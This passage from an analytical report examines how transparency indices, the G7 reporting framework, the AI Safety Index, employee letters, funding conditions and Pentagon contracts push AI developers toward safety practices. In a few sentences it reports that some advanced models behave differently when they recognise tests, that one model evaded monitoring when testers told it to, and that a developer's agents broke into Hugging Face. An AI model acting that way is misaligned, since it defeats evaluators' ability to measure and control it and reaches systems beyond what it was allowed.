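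*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies publish more about what their models can do than about the dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The researchers think commercial incentives explain much of this, since good capability scores attract customers while a published risk might help someone sue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks but few report results on safety, fairness and similar topics.

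A high score is not evidence that a company's models are safe. IBM scored 95 for a model that it estimated cost about $10 million to build. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, whose models are much more likely to reach dangerous thresholds, scored between 31 and 46.

#### How far disclosure fell

The score dropped from 58 to 41, but the two are not directly comparable because the two editions measured different things. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many of the adapted indicators were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

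The group of companies changed too. Averaging the published scores for companies that appear in both editions gives a much smaller fall:

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company in that year's index | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

(Wan and colleagues give two different scores for both Anthropic and Meta. These averages use the higher ones, which match the overall average in the paper.)

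About 11 of the 17 points therefore came from changes in which companies the index covered. Four newcomers that publish very little (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) lowered the 2025 average by about 8 points, and companies that appeared only in the 2024 edition had raised that year's average by about 3. The small change in the bottom row combines large movements in both directions. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other five fell, including Meta, which fell by 29.

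Some of the losses came from companies disclosing less, not from stricter scoring. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing how much computing power and energy it had used in training. Companies can stop making voluntary disclosures like these at any time, at least until a law requires them.

#### Whether companies disclosed more because researchers asked

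The researchers hoped from the start to influence companies as well as measure them. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

There is good evidence that the index led companies to disclose more in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) invited companies to write their own reports and tracked which information was new. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. The average score rose from 37 to 58, so roughly two-thirds of the rise came from information that companies released during the exercise. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a short document describing a model) for a model that was already in the 2023 index. OpenAI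 disclosed almost nothing new, and its score rose by one point.

Some of the new information was easy for companies to disclose. The most common topic of new disclosures was the workers who create training data, mainly because several companies said they didn't use such workers.

In 2025 the researchers sent each company its provisional scores, and the discussions that followed added an average of 9.7 points. Disclosure about model-weight security also improved. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing to show that they had kept their promise to secure model weights, but in the 2025 index, eight of 13 described how they prevented theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to their own requests. The two studies covered different groups of companies, and describing a security measure doesn't make it effective, but some companies seem not to have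 seen a reason to publish until somebody asked.

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 had an average score of 54, compared with 25 for the others. This gap overstates the effect of asking companies to report, because those that agree to take part are probably more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators they could find evidence for without a company's help, such as whether it had released its model's weights. Participants averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5. Participants were therefore somewhat more open to begin with, but not enough to explain a score twice as high.

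A similar selection effect appears among signatories of the EU code of practice, who scored 11 points higher than other companies. The code came out midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues doubt that it had affected how much companies disclosed.

Asking companies to report also works only while they are willing to answer. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached wrote a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined, as did Apple and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

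#### Who reads the reports

Customers seem to be the most influential readers. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. In 2025, the four companies that sold mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that served both businesses and consumers.

Business customers mostly care about risks to themselves. IBM advertises its models by warning about rivals that trained on pirated data, and training data is where companies like IBM stand out most in the index. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents has good reason to ask about copyright, but much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Customer pressure could therefore make companies much more open without the public learning more about catastrophic risks.

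### The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD launched a reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers in February 2025. A company answers 39 questions in seven sections, which cover risk assessment, security, transparency about its systems, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD then publishes the answers.

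*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) states that 24 organisations had submitted reports by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese and seven were American. The full group ranged from leading developers to three firms with fewer than ten employees. The researchers read all the reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved.

Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. The shortest was nine pages long and the longest 60. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as users of it, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. Thirteen described only company-wide practices, so a reader could learn that a company tests its models but not whether it tested a particular one properly. Bogen and colleagues defend some of this flexibility, arguing that a stricter form would suit fewer organisations. But they also found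 that participants were unsure who the reports were for.

The OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. According to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the analysis found that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. These include adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The reports are weak evidence of improvement, because companies described their own practices and there was no earlier round to compare with.

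The scheme also includes no check on whether the answers are true. The OECD lists participants on its website, but CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the listing is not an endorsement or certification. Participants can still benefit from being listed, whether or not they do what they report. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. They also mention interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Companies would probably be less willing to report if a bad report could hurt them, but outsiders would also have the most reason to read the reports in that case.

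The OECD has since revised the framework, and version 2.0 is open to organisations that use or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. If enough of the original participants update their answers, the OECD could compare each company's answers from different years. That would show whether companies describe more safety work than before, although the descriptions would still be self-reported.

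### System cards as an informal standard

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. It normally describes the model's capabilities, the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards and how well they worked, and any outside testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, compares the model's scores on biological tests with the thresholds OpenAI had set for them.

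System cards began as a habit among developers, and companies now risk criticism if they don't publish them. But because the standard is informal, nobody has the authority to decide which tests a card must include or how soon it must appear. The most important part of a card is the results of risk tests done before release, and nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index did not publish these at launch.

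#### Missing and thinner documents

Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report, though it had published one for Llama 2. The Llama 2 report listed the kinds of harmful request that the model should handle carefully, such as those involving terrorism or self-harm. Wan and colleagues could not find a similar list for Llama 4. Meta did publish a model card that included the carbon emissions from training, and it was the only large American technology company besides IBM to disclose anything about its models' environmental impact. Wan and colleagues do not give a reason for the missing report. Meta took part in the 2025 index, but its final score was about half of what it had been.

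OpenAI's card for o3, a 2025 model, contained less detail than its GPT-4 card about how the company deals with misuse. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained that it used human reviewers and automated systems to detect violations, and that it warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. In the o3 card, it mentioned only that the model could refuse to use an image tool if a request might break the rules. OpenAI may have kept enforcing its rules as before, so this is evidence of worse reporting, not of worse safeguards. OpenAI was one of the four companies that published risk tests on time.

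AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, published its missing model card and its training emissions when researchers asked in 2024. A year later it withheld the emissions for its next model, explaining that its cloud providers had their own sustainability programmes. Readers cannot work out from that explanation how much carbon the training produced.

Other companies gave more general reasons for not disclosing information. Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors, and perhaps attackers, reconstruct its methods. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about how a company builds a model, but a much less convincing reason to withhold safety test results, which usually reveal little about a model's design.

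#### What a punctual card can miss

A card published on launch day can still be late. OpenAI published Astra's card on the day the rollout began, but its staff had already been working with the model for about four weeks or more. It had voluntarily announced its concerns about the model during that time. Without such an announcement, outsiders learn nothing about a model while only its developer is using it, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

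An accurate card may also give the wrong impression. Rost argues that disclosure works when a company is hiding something experts would understand if they saw it, such as the formula behind a sentencing tool. It works less well for the most advanced models, because some of them recognise tests and behave differently during them. A company that honestly publishes every result can then pass its own mistaken impression of the model on to readers.

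Rost's argument rests on one person's ratings of six cases, and Rost acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern just as well as powerful models do. Disclosure can still be useful even if the argument is right. For example, the public learned from OpenAI that Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when testers told it to.

### Whether reporting changes safety work

Almost all the evidence so far shows that companies disclose more information when asked for it. Wan and colleagues add that some companies set up internal procedures for preparing their transparency reports. None of this evidence establishes that a company tested a model more thoroughly, strengthened a safeguard or delayed a release because it had to report.

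The best evidence that publicity can improve an AI product comes from facial recognition. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three systems and found much smaller gaps. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found gaps about as large as those first found in the original three. The comparison makes it unlikely that the whole industry was improving at the same rate anyway.

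That success depended on conditions that are mostly missing in frontier AI safety. Outsiders did the testing, so companies could not choose which results to publish. The fault was easy to measure, and anyone could check whether a company had fixed it. With a system card, by contrast, the company usually runs the tests, chooses which results to include and writes the description.

#### Finding gaps while writing the report

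Supporters of reporting can argue that the most useful changes may happen inside a company, where outsiders can't see them. To prepare a report, somebody has to ask several teams what they do, and the answers may be embarrassing. Bogen and colleagues conclude that preparing a report for the G7 framework had internal value for companies. They suggest it may push organisations with less developed procedures to improve them, and force those with better ones to coordinate.

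Some evidence supports the first half of this argument, that reporting exposes gaps. Several developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they did not have the information the researchers wanted. A company benefits from discovering such gaps in what it knows about its own model. The developers also said the information would be expensive to produce. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything.

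It is less clear that companies then close the gaps. Since 2025, a company has been able to earn some of the index's points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and cannot measure their energy use, but it rewards the company for identifying a gap even if the gap remains. The evidence from the G7 framework has a different weakness, because participants volunteered and have some reason to say the effort was worthwhile.

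OpenAI's experience suggests that reporting can leave serious problems undetected. The company was among the first to report under the G7 framework, which includes questions about how a developer identifies and manages risks. More than a year later, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI still had a gap in its monitoring of tests. Preparing the report may have helped the company find other problems, but it did not lead the company to close that gap in time. A question about which uses of its models nobody was monitoring might have been more likely to do so.

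## How ratings, press and employees put pressure on companies

A published report can influence a company only if at least one of the report's readers can harm it. Most critics of AI developers cannot fine them or stop a release, so they depend on the damage a bad reputation can do.

### What a company can lose

A company with a bad reputation may lose staff, customers, political goodwill or investors. Senior researchers can move to a competitor. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another developer. Customers can switch to another model, officials can refuse something the company needs, and investors may worry about lawsuits.

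These losses are part of *L* in the inequality from the first section, and *L* differs a lot between companies. In the earlier example, a firm ran a $2 million test because exposure would have cost it $10 million. If exposure would cost only $4 million, the expected benefit of testing falls to $1 million + 0.2 × $4 million = $1.8 million, so the firm skips the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably have more to lose than most developers from an accusation of carelessness. Both are public benefit corporations with missions to benefit humanity, and some of their staff presumably joined for that reason. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. It has promised less, so the same accusation is less at odds with its public claims. Chinese developers have more reason to worry about their regulators, who can suspend a service or revoke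 a licence, than about a poor grade from an American nonprofit.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

The Institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June from company documents, press reports, outside safety tests and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas with equal weight to get an overall score.

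The Institute published its first grades in *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and released two editions of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July and December 2025.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
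| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The largest rise came when the Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so some of it may reflect the new method. The two latest editions are easier to compare because the Institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel.

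Small changes in grade or rank still mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its old score, because the companies just above it fell. Only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth in December 2025. xAI's drop from fourth to seventh is more substantial, since it lost almost half its points.

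The Institute also campaigns for stricter rules, including the binding tiers described in the first section. In December 2025 it urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. One indicator in its Index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose marks partly because it disagrees with the Institute about policy. This is not a reason to dismiss the Index, because the outside panel sets the grades and the Institute publishes the evidence behind them.

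### Whether criticism changed what companies did

In July 2025 the Institute listed improvements that it thought each company could make with "relatively modest effort". It asked six companies to publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework. Eleven months later, only one of the six had done so, even in part.

| Company | What the Institute asked it to publish | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
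| Anthropic | Whistleblowing policy | Published a partial policy in December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Whistleblowing policy | Unpublished, but described to the Institute |
| Meta | Whistleblowing policy | Unpublished, but described to the Institute |
| xAI | Whistleblowing policy | Unpublished |
| Zhipu | The safety framework it promised at Seoul | None |
| DeepSeek | Safety framework | None |

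#### Anthropic's whistleblowing policy

The timing of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is consistent with the rating having had some influence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), an evidence sheet from November, reports that Anthropic had no public policy but had told the Institute it planned to share more soon. Anthropic published its policy the next month.

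However, companies also faced pressure from outside the Institute. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, had begun a public campaign for these policies in July. In September, California had passed a law requiring large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks.

AIWI's own commentary, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The claim about regulators is doubtful, because the California law took effect about two weeks after Anthropic published. But a duty to set up a reporting channel does not require a company to publish its policy. The law may explain why Anthropic had a policy ready, and the campaign and the Index may help explain why it published one.

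The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that the company had not published.

OpenAI updated its whistleblower policy in January 2026. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* notes that Anthropic had taken similar steps first and suggests that other companies might now feel pressure to do the same. Such competition would be a real effect of reputation, but the California law took effect in the same month and may also have prompted OpenAI's update.

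#### OpenAI's two reversals

The best evidence that criticism can change conduct predates the Index. In May 2024 the public learned that departing OpenAI employees would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Whistleblowers asked the US securities regulator to investigate, and OpenAI removed the requirement. It published its whistleblowing policy that October, two months before the first Index. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators. Whatever its motive, OpenAI changed its practice and not only its documents, because former employees could now criticise the company without losing equity.

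In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its profit-making arm from the control of its nonprofit. Critics wrote an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI changed course again, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Public criticism would probably have achieved less if the critics had not been able to appeal to officials with the legal power to block the plan.

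#### Companies that did not respond, or responded badly

Meta improved after several poor grades. It published a more detailed safety framework and answered the Institute's survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. But the reviewers linked its changed attitude to new leadership, and approaching legal deadlines in Europe and America gave several companies a reason to expand their frameworks.

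Meta used an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop her from promoting a book she had published about the company, Transformer reports. Another company sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative a cease-and-desist letter, but the group declined to name the company.

xAI had answered the survey in 2025 but did not answer it in 2026. A company that expects a bad grade can decide that cooperation isn't worth the effort, and the Institute then has less evidence about it. Some of xAI's fall may therefore reflect what it stopped disclosing instead of a decline in its safety work. The reviewers had more serious complaints as well, including that nothing in its procedures connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

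Press coverage brings the grades to people who would not read a long report. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, compared the December results to a poor school report. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. The Index urged Anthropic to restore its pledge, but Anthropic does not seem to have done so.

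### Employees as a source of pressure

Employees can see things that rating organisations cannot, such as whether a team ran a test properly or whether a manager ignored the result. This raises *p*, the inequality's term for the chance that somebody notices a breach. Transformer argues that whistleblowers may be the only way for outsiders to learn whether a company applies its voluntary standards.

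Most people who notice a problem tell their employer first. AIWI reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US securities regulator in 2021 had reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the regulator documented involved people who had done so. Because internal reporting is so common, the 95% figure makes it look more dangerous than it is, but the figure is still a good reason to ask what protection a company offers.

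The Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10 on 29 criteria, using whatever each company had published or described in the survey. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the other five scored above 1.0. Google did about as well as Anthropic without publishing its policy, so publication is a poor guide to quality. Even the highest-scoring companies got close to zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. The reviewers also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, citing complaints of retaliation at DeepMind, for example.

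Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but only if the person who leaves is free to explain why. OpenAI's old exit terms were so damaging because the people who knew most about the company had to choose between speaking out and keeping their equity. A resignation can also harm safety, because the company may lose someone who was arguing for more caution. Resigning is likely to work best when the employee is hard to replace or when others might follow.

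#### The letter on pacing AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

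The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anything of their employers or call for an immediate slowdown. As thezvi points out, this let people sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was or whether it was time to act. Some signatories held very different views, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

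The letter is also hard to treat as staff pressure on management, because so many managers signed it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. By June, both companies had already endorsed having an option to slow or pause development if their competitors did the same.

The companies' first responses committed them to nothing. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

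Several companies did more in the following months, but little of it can be traced to the letter. OpenAI's pauses in August had other causes, mainly the Hugging Face breach and the possibility that Astra had become Critical. In the September Accord, six companies agreed to meet regularly and establish standards. When Schulman signed the letter, he wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The Accord is a small step towards that, but it contains no method for slowing the whole industry.

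Anthropic's six-week delay in November is closer to the letter's subject. Amodei had signed the letter and then made a choice consistent with it. The letter may have influenced him, or he may already have held the view that led him to sign. The delay also complicates the letter's argument that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, since Anthropic did so at least briefly.

The letter's main effect may have been to show employees how many of their colleagues and competitors shared their concern. A manager can argue for a delay more easily if a rival company's chief scientist has publicly expressed the same worry. So far there is no direct evidence that this has changed a particular decision.

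### Whether customers choose by safety record

There is little evidence that customers prefer safer companies. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that business customers had asked about transparency, but those customers were mainly concerned with risks to themselves. The Index grades a whole company, while a customer usually chooses a model for a particular job. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

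At least one large customer has rejected a company because of its limits on use. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A reputation for caution can therefore lose a company sales, depending on the buyer. xAI, by contrast, has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints".

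A better test would follow the sales of companies whose grades changed sharply, such as xAI, while allowing for changes in price and model quality. That would be difficult, because a new model can attract or lose far more customers than any safety grade.

### Whether ratings reward documents instead of conduct

A company can improve its grade by documenting more, so critics can fairly ask whether the Index measures safety or documentation. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume their official reports are true. It also gave companies with no safety framework a little credit for signing outside commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

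The grades for safety frameworks give some support to this objection. Between the last two editions, Anthropic removed its general pledge to pause and Meta relaxed its ban on releasing high-risk models. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade in this area rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. Both companies had written more detailed frameworks, and the reviewers gave Anthropic credit for new provisions on outside review. A company can evidently earn a better grade for its framework while weakening the most important commitments in it.

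Defenders of ratings can reply that a good index also includes test results and incidents. The section on current harms uses four outside sets of safety tests, and since 2026 it has also covered incidents. This evidence affected grades. xAI failed the section after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-, although it improved in four of the other five areas, and reviewers criticised its record on children's safety.

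Current harms make up only a sixth of the overall score, however. If OpenAI's grade in that area fell from C to F and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop from 2.28 to about 1.9, a C- that is still well ahead of Meta in fourth place. The panel could give incidents more weight, but it would then have to decide how to treat companies that report their own failures and those that keep quiet about them.

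Incidents can also happen too late to affect a rating. The July 2026 Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad testing. The Hugging Face breach happened that same month, but the Institute had stopped collecting evidence in early June, so the reviewers could not have considered it. They had noticed a related weakness, though. OpenAI had told the Institute that outside testing finished only after staff had been using a model widely for some time, and the Index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins.

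## How grants, contracts, investors and insurers attach conditions

A funder or customer can turn a recommendation into a requirement by making it a condition of payment. The payer names a standard, the recipient certifies that it complies, and the payer can withhold the money, or sometimes recover it, if the certification is false. The standard remains voluntary in the sense that anyone can decline the money.

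How strongly a funding condition affects a recipient depends on how much income is at stake, how likely the payer is to notice a breach, and how likely it is to then cut the recipient off. Suppose a biosafety standard costs a university $3 million a year to follow, and $200 million in grants depends on it. If the funder has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a breach and a one-in-four chance of then withdrawing the money, the expected loss from ignoring the standard is 0.1 × 0.25 × $200 million = $5 million. This is more than the cost of following the standard, so the university complies. If the university knows that the funder never withdraws money, the expected loss is zero however large the grants are.

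### The NIH rules on recombinant DNA

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the government's main funder of medical research. Its guidelines cover experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA, meaning genetic material that scientists have joined together or made artificially. The University of Oregon tells its researchers that these guidelines, despite their name, are "a term and condition of NIH funding".

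If an institution receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research, all such research that it conducts or sponsors must follow NIH's rules, whoever pays for it. A company that commissions an experiment at a university therefore usually has to accept the same rules. If one laboratory breaks them, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for all recombinant DNA research at the institution. Because other laboratories could lose their grants, the university has good reason to supervise even work that NIH doesn't know about. Stanford University's *NIH Guidelines*, a page for its researchers, makes every investigator responsible for following the rules, with or without NIH money.

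The guidelines use risk tiers. They sort disease-causing agents into four groups and match the amount of oversight to the experiment:

| Example of an experiment | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin | Approval from NIH and a local committee before starting |
| Growing more than 10 litres of culture | Approval from the local committee before starting |
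| Making a molecule with no more than two-thirds of a virus's genome | Notice to the local committee on starting |
| Combining DNA from certain species that exchange it naturally | Nothing, because the work is exempt |

The local Institutional Biosafety Committee does most of the checking. The researcher makes the first risk assessment, which the guidelines describe as "ultimately a subjective process", and the committee must approve the assessment. NIH approves the committee's membership and inspects laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents. *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of NIH's grant terms, also requires institutions to publish the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 2025, with redactions where the rules allow.

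This design has some weaknesses. The committee belongs to an institution that normally investigates and reports its own breaches, even though it would lose money if NIH learned of a serious one. Anyone can complain to NIH, but an outsider would rarely know enough to do so. The heaviest penalty may be too severe to use because it would punish many scientists who had done nothing wrong, though NIH can take the milder step of requiring the institution to get NIH's approval before starting projects. None of this shows how often laboratories break the rules or how often NIH has stopped paying.

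Companies that take no NIH money for this research are mostly free to ignore the guidelines. Because NIH has no funding to withhold from them, it encourages them to follow the guidelines voluntarily and has to make the terms easier to accept. At a company that follows them voluntarily, a committee member with a direct financial interest in a project can help approve it, as long as the member is not working on it. The company can also ask NIH to treat its data as trade secrets.

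### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A funder can also influence businesses it does not fund by restricting which suppliers its recipients may use. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist providers, and a malicious customer could order part of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, a provider compares each ordered sequence with known ones and flags the order if the best match is a regulated pathogen or toxin.

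The US government first recommended nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Industry turned the advice into its own standards, and the government revised its guidance in 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then made screening a condition of federal research funding. Under its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), recipients would have to buy only from providers that followed the recommended practices. A provider that ignored them would have lost every federally funded laboratory as a customer, though no law required it to screen.

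The requirement is now in doubt. In May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff was still asking in a letter whether it had done so (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Legis1 reported in July 2026 that Congress's researchers could not find out either. In early September, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, still described the replacement as yet to come. An administration can create a funding condition without Congress, and the next administration can undo it just as quickly.

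Even if the framework worked, a buyer with private money could still go to a provider that doesn't screen. ARI, an advocacy group, urged Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes a June 2026 open letter in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. Many of the people who know this standard best evidently don't think funding conditions are enough.

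### Conditions on AI grants and computing time

In AI, public research funders, national computing programmes and charities that pay for safety research could all require recipients to follow a testing standard, but it is hard to find a well-documented case in which one of them withdrew support because a recipient broke such a standard.

A rule modelled on the NIH guidelines would apply to every model a university trained, including those trained with private money. A public programme that provides computing could probably enforce the rule more easily than a grant-maker, because it can measure how much computing a project uses and shut off access the same day. But these programmes mainly help researchers who cannot afford frontier-scale training, so the rule would miss the most capable models. Charities that fund safety research face a selection effect, because their applicants are likely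 to be careful already.

### Government contracts for AI

Governments buy AI as well as funding research, and their contracts already require developers to meet some standards. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance and obtained the highest cloud security certification for unclassified government data. But these requirements mainly protect the government's own information, and a model that meets them can still be dangerous to the public.

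Customers also ask developers to loosen safeguards, sometimes for good reasons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for public health work. A safeguard designed for anonymous customers may be too strict for an agency that studies dangerous diseases.

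#### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) begins its account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic with a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

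In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two bans, arguing that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

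On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security, or might instead use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company.

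The negotiations are good evidence that a buyer can change a developer's position, because Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions. They are also evidence that some commitments can survive heavy pressure, because Anthropic accepted serious losses to keep the two bans. Those bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

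Those losses went well beyond the original contract. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
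|---|---|---|
| Decided | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law (section 3252) | Federal supply chain law (section 4713) |
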